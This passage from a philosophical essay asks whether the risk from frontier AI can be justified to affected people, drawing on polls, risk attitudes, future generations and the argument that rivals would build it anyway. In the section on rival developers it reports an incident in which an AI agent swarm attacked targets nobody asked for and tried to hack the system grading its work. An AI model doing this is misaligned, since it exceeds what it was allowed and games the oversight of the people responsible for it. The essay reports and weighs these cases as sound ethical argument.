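| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |

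About the same share of people said AI is moving "too fast" in the AP-NORC and Pew polls, even though only Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. This suggests that people who say "too fast" are not just guessing, but the polls were seven months apart.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, each of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. It includes only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Wording changed the size of the gap. When Pew asked about AI's growing use in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's March poll offered no middle answer, and 55% expected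 AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm.

These answers don't show how many people object to a catastrophic risk. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, worries mostly that self-driving trucks will take his job. Someone can also be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking the chance is one in a million. Roser fairly concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk, but the question doesn't measure how large they think it is or whether they would accept it.

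Concern about extinction doesn't always affect what people want from politics. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI may think nobody can do anything about it, or the risk may feel less real to them than everyday concerns such as rent.

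Few Americans want AI development to continue at its current speed, but most would not stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

An Australian survey came closer to asking how much risk people would accept. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. That is one death a year for every 53 million people worldwide, about a fiftieth of the risk that Britain's regulator calls broadly acceptable. By the university's comparison, experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times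 higher than aviation's. But people can easily say they expect extreme safety when they don't have to say what they would give up for it. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, adds that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more if the law required measures such as safety testing and independent audits, so many objections may depend on how developers behave.

People elsewhere are often more enthusiastic. When Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83% of respondents in China thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. In China and several other countries, Ipsos's respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population, so they are unlikely to include someone like Chisomo.

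### Objecting and having a reason to object

Whether most people object to a risk is a separate question from whether someone could reasonably reject it. If most people in a town oppose a vaccine because of a false rumour, they object without good reason. The neighbours of a factory that is secretly leaking poison have excellent reason to object, but they don't because they don't know about the leak. Reasonable rejection also doesn't require a majority, because even if 95% of people were happy with a launch, the other 5% might have the strongest complaint against it.

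Polls can still be evidence of what people could reasonably reject, because a philosopher or an engineer can easily be wrong about the generic reasons that Scanlon's test relies on. If people keep objecting after hearing the likely benefits, a developer should suspect that it has left something out of its calculations, such as people's wish to understand the world they live in.

Survey answers are better evidence when the question mentions a tradeoff. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation. Most respondents accepted slower progress in exchange for safety, at least in a survey.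 In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Together, these answers are fairly good evidence against a principle that lets each company decide how much safety is enough, but much weaker evidence against building frontier AI at all.

A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear from experts on several sides before they give an opinion, would provide better evidence. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on AI could hear estimates of the risk and of how many people would die during a delay, then choose between launching now, waiting and never launching.

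### Cautious people and bold people

People who agree about every fact might still disagree about a launch, because some are more willing to take risks. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. People who rated themselves one point higher agreed, on average, about a fifth of a point more with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if cautious and bold people judge the same gamble differently.

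The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that both can be rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she lets people weight a good outcome by a function of its probability *p* instead of by *p* itself. A cautious person might use *p*², so that a 90% chance of surviving counts 81% as much as certain survival.

We can replace the chance of surviving with these weights in Bostrom's calculation for someone with 40 years left. The first row of the table gives the earlier thresholds, and the other rows give the highest risk a more cautious person should accept if the alternative is never launching.

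| Weight given to a chance *p* of surviving | If success gives her 60 years | If success gives her 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 33% | 97% |
| *p*² | 18% | 83% |
| *p*³ | 13% | 69% |

Caution matters a lot when the benefits are modest, but it can't by itself explain why someone would turn down centuries of life to avoid a 5% risk.

In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak also says that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. If a stranger asked you to look after her savings and you couldn't reach her, you shouldn't put all of them into one start-up, even if you would do so with your own. In later work on climate policy, she concludes that we should give extra weight to the worse outcomes but still give some weight to the better ones.

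The rule is harder to apply to AI because we know that people's attitudes to risk differ. If a developer assumes that everyone is as cautious as the most cautious reasonable person, Leo's bolder friends will miss a gamble they would like to take. In *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021), Tobey Scharding proposes instead to work out a population's average risk preference and permit only risks that do not exceed it, so that nobody could veto a risk just by being unusually cautious.

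Averages can hide a lot of disagreement, though. Suppose the highest risks that five people would accept for the same benefit are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 25%. The average is 6.6%, which is more than four of the five would accept, because one person's limit is so high. Using the median of 2% would reduce that person's influence, but it would still expose two people to more risk than they would accept.

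A contractualist asks who would lose more if their own attitude to risk did not prevail. If the choice is between launching now and in three years, most bold people lose little by waiting, whereas cautious people who are outvoted face a danger they would have refused. That is a good reason to set the limit on risk well below the average that people would accept. But this reasoning may not hold for people like Ruth, who may die during the delay. Even a very cautious person in her position might prefer the launch, because waiting is more dangerous for her.

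### When people also disagree about the odds

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. When estimates differ this much, letting each person refuse based on their own estimate lets the most frightened person decide for everyone, and letting developers rely on theirs leaves the decision to the most confident developer.

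We can't just leave the question to whoever knows most, because people's views also affect what they choose to learn. The same survey found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. Perhaps learning about the dangers makes people worry, or perhaps worried people are more likely to learn about them. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk aren't typical of the public either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5% before the event began, compared with 16.2% on a similar question in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers.

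Even unanimous agreement can be worthless when people disagree about the odds. Suppose there are two equally powerful countries, and whichever controls superintelligence gains 10 while the other loses 10. Citizens of each think their own side has an 80% chance of getting control, so they expect to gain 6, and everyone votes to build it. But those chances add up to 160%, so both sides can't be right. If each country has a 50% chance, the expected gain is zero, and any risk of extinction makes building it worse for everyone than not building it. Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

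People's consent has the most force when it rests on estimates of the risk that they could defend to each other, even if those estimates differ. Someone other than the developer should assess the evidence, because the developer profits from a low estimate. People who distrust the assessment also need a way to challenge it.

### Can a government agree for everyone?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough alone to lift the prohibition. But the statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify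 whether "public" means Americans or everyone.

Existing laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires a developer to get public approval before it builds a more dangerous system. The information disclosed under these laws can help people decide later whether to consent. But a developer that complies can't claim that voters have authorised the risk, because no legislature has debated a 5% chance of extinction and voted to accept it.

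If the US Congress held that vote after honest hearings, Americans on the losing side would have some reason to accept the result, as they accept other laws they opposed. That reason would be weaker than usual, because voters can normally reverse a mistake at the next election but could not reverse extinction.

People in other countries would have no such reason. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and Chisomo can't vote in their elections. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific until 1974. French voters had elected the governments that ordered the tests, but that gave Australians no reason to accept the fallout. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. France then announced that it would stop, so the court dropped the cases without deciding whether the tests were lawful.

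A country has less need of other countries' consent when it forbids a dangerous system than when it permits one. Congress would not need Malawi's permission to ban such a system on American soil, because a ban exposes nobody in Malawi to a new danger, although it might delay cures. Congress may still need other countries' help to make the ban work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The governments that must cooperate are the ones with the chips and the researchers. Together they could prevent a launch, but if they agreed to permit one, they would still be risking everyone else's lives.

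A worldwide vote would include the people those governments leave out, but it might not produce the result that people who want AI development to stop are hoping for. More than half of the world's adults live in Asia, where many people seem much more hopeful about AI than Americans are. Anyone who says development is wrong because people have not agreed to it must accept that they might agree if asked.

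No such vote is likely soon. A treaty negotiated by most governments would be the nearest substitute, though some of those governments don't represent their own people. Malawi could at least use the negotiations to demand treatments for its citizens in return for bearing the risk, which Chisomo couldn't do alone.

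## Can future people object to the risk?

Malawi's negotiators could speak for Chisomo, but nobody can ask her great-grandchildren what they want. Scanlon's test can still include them, because it depends on what people have reason to reject, and he applies it to everyone who will ever actually exist. The test is harder to apply to a decision about frontier AI, because the decision will also affect who those people are and whether there are any.

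| Future people | Example | Do they have a complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Those who will exist whatever we decide | A baby due next spring | Yes, like anyone alive today |
| Those who will exist only because of what we decide | A girl born in 2040 whose parents met after AI took their jobs | Philosophers disagree |
| Those who will never exist because humanity dies out | The grandchildren she would have had | Most contractualists say no |

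About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly 100 million future people are already in the womb. They will exist whatever developers do next month. A system that killed everyone in 2030 would take more years from them than from almost anyone else, so they have at least as strong a complaint as we do. But a decision as large as whether to launch superintelligence would soon change when almost everyone conceives their children, and often with whom.

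### Leo's daughter

Suppose governments must either let developers build superintelligence in 2027 or make them wait until 2047. If developers build it in 2027, Leo loses his job, moves to another city and has a daughter, Ada, in 2040 with a woman he meets there. If they wait, he stays where he is and has a son with someone else. Even with the same partner, conceiving a month later would combine a different egg and sperm and produce a different child.

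Now suppose the early launch goes badly without killing anyone. The developers permanently lose control of the AI, which then runs the world in a way no human can change. Ada is healthy and glad to be alive, but she has no say in anything important. If we had waited, safety researchers would have had twenty more years, and Leo's son would probably have grown up free.

The early launch has not made Ada worse off, though she seems to be just the person who could complain about it. A complaint depends on what someone loses compared with an alternative. If we had waited, Ada would never have existed, and her life is worth living. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

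*Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) discusses one of Parfit's cases. A community buries nuclear waste where it will be safe for at least three centuries, because this slightly raises people's standard of living. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people die at about 40 of an incurable disease. None of them would have existed if the community had chosen the safer policy. Even so, it seems obvious that the community treated them badly.

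### Whoever is alive in 2040

Scanlon, quoted in Martin's *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024), suggests that the objections that count are those anyone would have "in virtue of being in a certain position", such as living with severe pollution because of an earlier policy. He adds that he does not have "a worked-out view of the matter".

Kumar notes that contractualists already use generic reasons, because a driver can't find out what every pedestrian wants. "Whoever is alive in 2040" describes a standpoint, just as "pedestrian" does. Anyone who occupies it will have reason to want some control over their own life, and developers can know this today without knowing who will be born. If they ignore that reason, they wrong Ada, because she turns out to occupy that standpoint.

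He thinks we talk about risk in this general way all the time. Suppose a couple ignore medical advice to take a drug for six months before conceiving, and their child is born healthy. They still put their child at risk, even though nobody could have said which child it would be. Whether they did so depends on what they could have known about "their child" when they decided.

Parfit imagined that someone like Ada might say she was glad about the decision and waive any right it had violated. Kumar replies that being glad to exist doesn't make the decision justifiable. Even if Ada can't regret the launch, she can still blame the developers for caring so little about the people who would have to live with its consequences.

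Martin thinks the appeal to standpoints fails on either of two readings. If the objection belongs to the standpoint, contractualists are no longer justifying anything to a person, because a standpoint is only a description. If the objection belongs to Ada, she is complaining that the launch made things worse for "people born in 2040", although it did not make them worse for her, and contractualists normally require people to object on their own behalf.

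Martin describes a health programme that can offer one of two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B, but costs more and suits different patients. The people who receive B would have had no treatment under A, so it would be odd to say that choosing B wronged them. Yet if we consider only the standpoint of a "future patient", each of them can object that A would have been better for future patients.

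This example is less damaging to Kumar's argument than it looks. The description "future patient" is misleading because it leaves out the pain relief these people have reason to want. Describing Ada as "someone born in 2040" leaves out only that she would not otherwise have existed, and Martin accepts that an interest in existing does not belong in a standpoint. Martin's other point is harder to answer, because we still have to say what Ada herself can object to.

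A future person could object without comparing her life to any alternative. Living under a power that nobody can question or remove is bad for her, whatever would have happened otherwise. Martin treats this as a separate view, but Kumar accepts a version of it. He thinks a burden is itself a reason to object, and that we then ask whether a different principle would have left nobody as badly burdened. It is hard to decide which burdens count, because everyone suffers and dies, yet parents don't wrong their children just by having them. A permanent loss of control seems bad enough to count on any sensible version of this view, but slightly lower incomes in 2100 may not be.

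Some rights theorists also think future people have claims on us now. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that even people in the distant future already have moral status as "expected persons", and with it at least some rights.

### The people who would never be born

If the launch in 2027 kills everyone instead, neither Ada nor any other child of Leo's will live. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that preventing their existence does not by itself wrong anyone. She considers four reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. A contractualist can accept only the last two as reasons, because only pain, death and trauma happen to someone.

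Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, set out her reasoning before criticising it. On her view, we wrong someone when we fail to take their interests into account. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create a person, that person never exists and so bears no burden. She treats existence as something we need before we can have interests, rather than as an interest itself.

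A developer that caused human extinction would still have to answer for a great deal. The 8.2 billion people it killed would have complaints about their deaths and about any pain and fear beforehand. Leo could also complain about losing the chance to have children. But these are all complaints of people now alive, and the absence of future people would not strengthen them.

The argument also implies that extinction would wrong nobody if everyone freely decided not to have children. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) classes Scanlon's contractualism among the views on which extinction can be wrong only because of how it comes about. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

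Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists can accept that possible people have claims. They rely on Parfit's last paper, which argues that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than not existing. If we could have created Ada and given her a good life but didn't, we rejected an outcome that would have been good for her. They see no reason why a principle can be rejected for burdening someone but not for failing to benefit them.

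If possible people could object to not existing as strongly as people we had harmed could object to the harm, we could justify hardly any principle, because almost everything we do prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit. That is plausible, but it makes each claim too weak to decide much on its own. On the ex ante view, each claim has almost no weight. One couple's chromosomes can combine in about 70 trillion ways, so any particular possible person has practically no chance of being born even if humanity survives. Extinction could therefore take very little from any one of them, and their claims would matter only if we added them up.

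### Why it might matter that humanity survives

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He expects most people to feel "profound dismay", even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. He also thinks many of their activities would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher, for example, is working towards a cure that may be decades away and would mostly help people not yet born.

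Some of the dismay would be about friends and relatives dying young. Scheffler therefore also considers a world where everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody there dies early, but he thinks people would still lose much of their interest in science, politics and even art.

If he is right, people now alive have a personal complaint about extinction as well as one about being killed. The complaint about extinction adds little if AI kills everyone next year, because the researcher's death would end her work anyway. It adds more if humanity dies out slowly, for example because a misaligned system leaves everyone alive but prevents them from having children.

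In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that we already care about things that need a future, including humanity itself. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in her review of the book, objects to one way of reading this. She thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of future people partly so that she can feel better about her own life while she hangs out the laundry. Scheffler denies that he means this, and says we have an interest in future generations' survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that this interest then adds nothing to our existing reasons for caring about them.

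Their disagreement is awkward for contractualists. The self-interested version, which Greaves finds grotesque, fits Scanlon's theory most easily because it concerns how the objector's own life goes.

Frick, who defended the ex ante view of the vaccines, thinks the main loss in extinction would be humanity itself. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so we have reason to preserve it, much as we have reason to preserve an animal species. This reason is impersonal, so it falls outside Scanlon's test. Scanlon similarly thinks you can object to a theme park in the Grand Canyon because you would lose the view, but not on behalf of the canyon. On Frick's view, extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths. Making humanity as large as possible still wouldn't count in a developer's favor, because preserving something valuable doesn't require making more of it.

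Longtermists think the loss of future lives would be by far the greatest harm of extinction. Greaves offers 10 million billion as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live if humanity does not die out early. On that estimate, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 500 trillion future lives, more than a million times the expected 410 million deaths among people now alive. Torres, who is sceptical of such arguments, notes that some longtermists count people in computer simulations and arrive at 10<sup>58</sup>.

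Even the smaller estimate of future lives greatly changes how long we should wait for safer AI. Ten years of delay might mean 620 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. If we count future lives equally, that delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16 million. When we counted only people now alive, a one-year delay had to cut it by about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people therefore affects the answer far more than his assumptions about ageing or discounting.

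### How strong would their complaints be?

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran assumes that future people can complain just as we can, and she sets aside the non-identity problem and changes in population size. She still finds most of their complaints extremely weak, because we can usually change a distant person's prospects only very slightly. The ex post view doesn't make the complaints stronger, since a catastrophe would harm everyone together.

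Curran acknowledges that this reasoning also has uncomfortable results for people alive today. In one example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city unless the government pays for an engineering project. The same money could instead save one patient, Donald, from certain death. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, but Donald's complaint is 2,000 times as strong as any resident's, so contractualism seems to require treating him instead of funding the project.

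One of her replies is that we should judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protected about 2,400 such cities from independent risks would have a 70% chance of saving at least one. It could then justify the programme to the patients it turned away by pointing to people it expected to save. She admits that this reasoning would also justify a useless project if it were part of a good programme.

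Her other reply depends on why the odds are low. Earthquake-resistant buildings work well, and are unlikely to save anyone in a given year only because earthquakes are rare. Over a long enough period, they probably will save people. Attempts to help people in the far future are unlikely to succeed because we have little control over what happens then, and considering a longer period doesn't give us more control.

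That explains why a donor may owe distant people very little, but it is a poor defence for a developer. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of control. Anyone alive in 2300 would have roughly a 5% chance of living under the AI's control, so we should discount their complaint no more than our own. We can rarely predict an act's effects three centuries later, but a permanent loss of control would, by definition, still matter then.

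### Surviving without control

Extinction would leave no future people to complain, but a great many people might be born after a permanent loss of control to AI. The strength of their complaint would depend on how the AI treated them. If it made their lives not worth living, the non-identity problem would not arise, and Kumar thinks they could clearly reject the principle that allowed the launch. If it kept them in comfort, they could still complain that nothing important depended on their choices, which Scanlon counts as a loss in itself.

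Counting these complaints could have the perverse result that a developer could make its plans easier to justify by ensuring that nobody would survive if it lost control of the AI. At today's birth rate, about 130 billion people would be born under the AI's control over the next thousand years. If each of their complaints were a tenth as strong as a complaint about death and we added them up, they would amount to 13 billion deaths, compared with 8.2 billion if everyone were killed now.

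Hardly anyone would accept that, and Ada would presumably rather exist. Strict pairwise comparison avoids that conclusion, because Leo's complaint about being killed is stronger than Ada's about how she has to live. Contractualists who allow complaints to add up need another answer. Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving would provide one, but it comes from outside Scanlon's theory.

A developer also can't answer Ada's complaint by saying that extinction might come first. Kumar thinks a policy that puts future people at serious risk for a small benefit is wrong even if nobody ever lives to suffer from it.

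### Counting the benefits in the same way

If possible people can't object to never existing, a developer can't justify a risk of death to Leo by arguing that superintelligence would let trillions of people live happily across the galaxy. Those people would have no complaint if the developer held back, so their happiness can't outweigh Leo's complaint. Someone who counts their happiness as a benefit also has to count its loss if humanity dies out. On Greaves's figures, that loss is a very strong reason to wait, at least if a safer launch would lead to the same future.

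If "whoever is alive in 2100" can complain about a loss of control, they can also complain about a permanent ban on superintelligence that leaves them to grow old and die as we do. That strengthens the case for eventually building it, but does little to show that we should build it in 2027 rather than 2047, since people alive in 2100 could have treatments for aging either way.

Judging a launch from this standpoint can also mislead us. Nobody is alive in 2100 if humanity has died out, so the standpoint covers only the cases in which people survived. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone could look as good from there as a safe one. We have to judge the risk of extinction from the position of the people it would kill.

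### Could AI systems take our place?

Some people in the AI industry think the future could go well without humans. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay that attacks this idea, calls it successionism. It quotes the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Rich Sutton, who was asked about AI causing human extinction and said that if humans were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK." Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, has reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step".

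Sutton and Page seem impressed mainly by intelligence. A utilitarian argument for successors is that AI systems, if they can be conscious, might get far more happiness than humans from the same resources, so a universe full of them could contain more well-being than one full of us. Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such systems "super-beneficiaries". They discuss a compromise in which AI systems would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

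Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% would accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, not survey results. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians it names want humanity to die out. The more plausible concern it raises is that people who value a future full of happy AI systems will accept a higher risk to humans to get it.

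On Finneron-Burns's argument, an AI system that nobody has built can't complain about not existing, just as a child nobody has conceived can't. The happiness it would have therefore can't justify killing people who are already here. If conscious AI systems exist when we make the decision, we may owe them decent treatment, but that doesn't require us to let them replace us.

A utilitarian has to take the argument more seriously, but she also has reasons to doubt it. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and if they can't, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness. And if a system killed us because its developers had lost control of it, the developers would not have chosen what it did next, so even someone who would welcome happy successors shouldn't assume that the system would produce them. It might fill the galaxy with machines that were unconscious or miserable.

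If the survival of humanity is what matters, as Frick thinks, the answer depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns points out in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word in many ways and have not agreed on its meaning. AI systems could not continue our species, but they might continue our mathematics or play our music. They would give Scheffler's cancer researcher less reason to look for a cure, since they don't get cancer and would not benefit from one.

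The AI Frontiers essay recommends Eigenism, in which we care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This would stop us from giving up our own lives for machines we have no connection to. But a developer in California has very little connection to Chisomo, and even less to someone born in 2300, so Eigenism could also justify exposing both to danger. Contractualists can reject successionism without caring less about strangers, because neither Leo nor Chisomo has any reason to accept being killed so that a machine can be happy.

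## Does it help that someone else would build it anyway?

A developer could accept that Leo and Chisomo have strong complaints about a dangerous launch but deny that those complaints are against the developer. It could argue that if it closed, its competitors would carry on, and Leo and Chisomo would face the same risk or a larger one. It would say we should compare its work with a world in which its rivals build superintelligence without it, because a world in which nobody builds superintelligence is not an available option.

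This argument predates most of the companies that rely on it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI later that year. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause. That July he announced his own company, xAI, saying he would rather pause but didn't think it was realistic.

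Amodei gives Anthropic's current reasons in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, he argues that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, he adds that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. He calls the method a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety research and match its practices to avoid losing staff and customers to it. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe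 AI.

For the argument to work, others must be ready to build superintelligence if the company stops, their version must be more dangerous, and the company must lower the total risk by taking part.

### Would the others carry on?

At the moment, someone else probably would build it. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym 2026). If one company stopped, the others could soon reach the same point. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

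But the people who signed it want a way to slow down, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If Anthropic is racing because OpenAI is, and OpenAI is racing because Anthropic is, each company is treating the other's racing as fixed when it is helping to cause it. Each company could then be right that the others would go ahead without it, even though all of them would stop if they could stop together.

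### Would their version be more dangerous?

Amodei's main example of the danger is an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of its agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that was grading their work. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei says it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure. Similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic also left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for eleven months. It may still be more careful than its rivals, but these incidents give an outsider little reason to think the difference is large.

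Each developer can also believe it is the careful one. Suppose three companies each think their own system would carry a 10% risk and their rivals' systems would carry 20%. They can't all be right. If the true figure is 15% for each, the risk is the same whichever company wins the race, and none of them has reduced it by joining.

The premise is more convincing when the rival is an authoritarian government. Such a government might be as good at alignment as Anthropic and could then keep itself in power with a system that works perfectly. That is a reason to stay ahead of that government, but not to race other American companies.

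### Does taking part lower the total risk?

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with rough figures. He argues that if Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going right when it moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping while others continue looks unwise.

However, a company that stays in the race may not win it. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence lowers the total risk from 40% to about 33%, not to 20%. Its presence may also make everyone else hurry. If that adds more than about seven percentage points to the risk, people would be safer without Anthropic.

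Nobody has measured how much a company speeds up the field by joining it. Amodei admits a "real tension", because the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. Amodei also says that a company can raise standards without being in the lead. Mowshowitz therefore thinks running both races is not worth it, at least if Anthropic's own standards are too low, as he believes they are.

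Anthropic's history suggests that competition changes what a company is willing to do. Carlsmith finds some evidence that early investors thought it had committed not to push the frontier. He believes its reluctance was genuine, since it took costly steps to hold back, but the company now pushes the frontier.

Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on average, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. One weakness he points out in this thought experiment is that it requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be doing safety research at other companies, and could have made a less careful rival more careful.

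A company might be wrong to build frontier AI even if doing so lowers the total risk. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be making the weapons, and that the utilitarian overlooked this.

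If killing people is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing them, a developer needs more than a small reduction in total risk to justify building. On RogerDearnaley's figures, a launch carries a 20% risk if Anthropic is responsible for it and a 40% risk if someone else is. If we count a death that Anthropic causes as twice as bad as one it fails to prevent, the two launches are equally bad, even before we allow for the chance that Anthropic loses the race.

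### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith accepts much of the case against the companies, including the one he joined. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't yet justify the risk, so only the prospect that someone else will build it anyway could justify taking it. He warns that people can use this prospect as a bad excuse, for example because they want to be "part of the action".

His view of the risk depends on his view of safety research. He does not think any developer has an adequate plan. Unless alignment turns out to be easy, he thinks our best hope is to have AI systems that are not yet superintelligent do most of the research. People would struggle to check the results, and some of the systems might be working against them. He spent much of a year writing up the most promising version of this plan, and doing so made him more pessimistic.

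Carlsmith's remedy, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), is "capability restraint", our ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Governments and companies would use coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody built superintelligence until we understood far better how to do it safely. He acknowledges that this could make other dangers worse, such as extreme concentrations of power.

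He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let Anthropic or its rivals build superintelligence with what we know today. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down by itself in the world we have, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it shares freely.

In a footnote, Carlsmith considers an argument that Anthropic should stop now. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Some decision theorists think people in this position should follow the policy they would want everyone like them to follow, which here would be to stop. Carlsmith replies that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, say they will race regardless of what anyone else does, so Anthropic can't influence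 them by choosing a policy it hopes they will share.

This is a good reason not to assume that everyone would follow Anthropic's example, but it applies only to the reckless companies and doesn't excuse racing against a competitor that would stop if Anthropic did. The size of the lead also matters. If the nearest reckless company is a year behind, the careful companies could spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. So the footnote could justify staying ahead of a reckless rival, but not going as fast as possible.

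### When every developer has the same excuse

Suppose we adopt the principle that a developer may add to the danger whenever others would create at least as much danger without that developer's involvement. Under Scanlon's test, we must consider what would happen if everyone could act on this principle, not just the company that proposes it.

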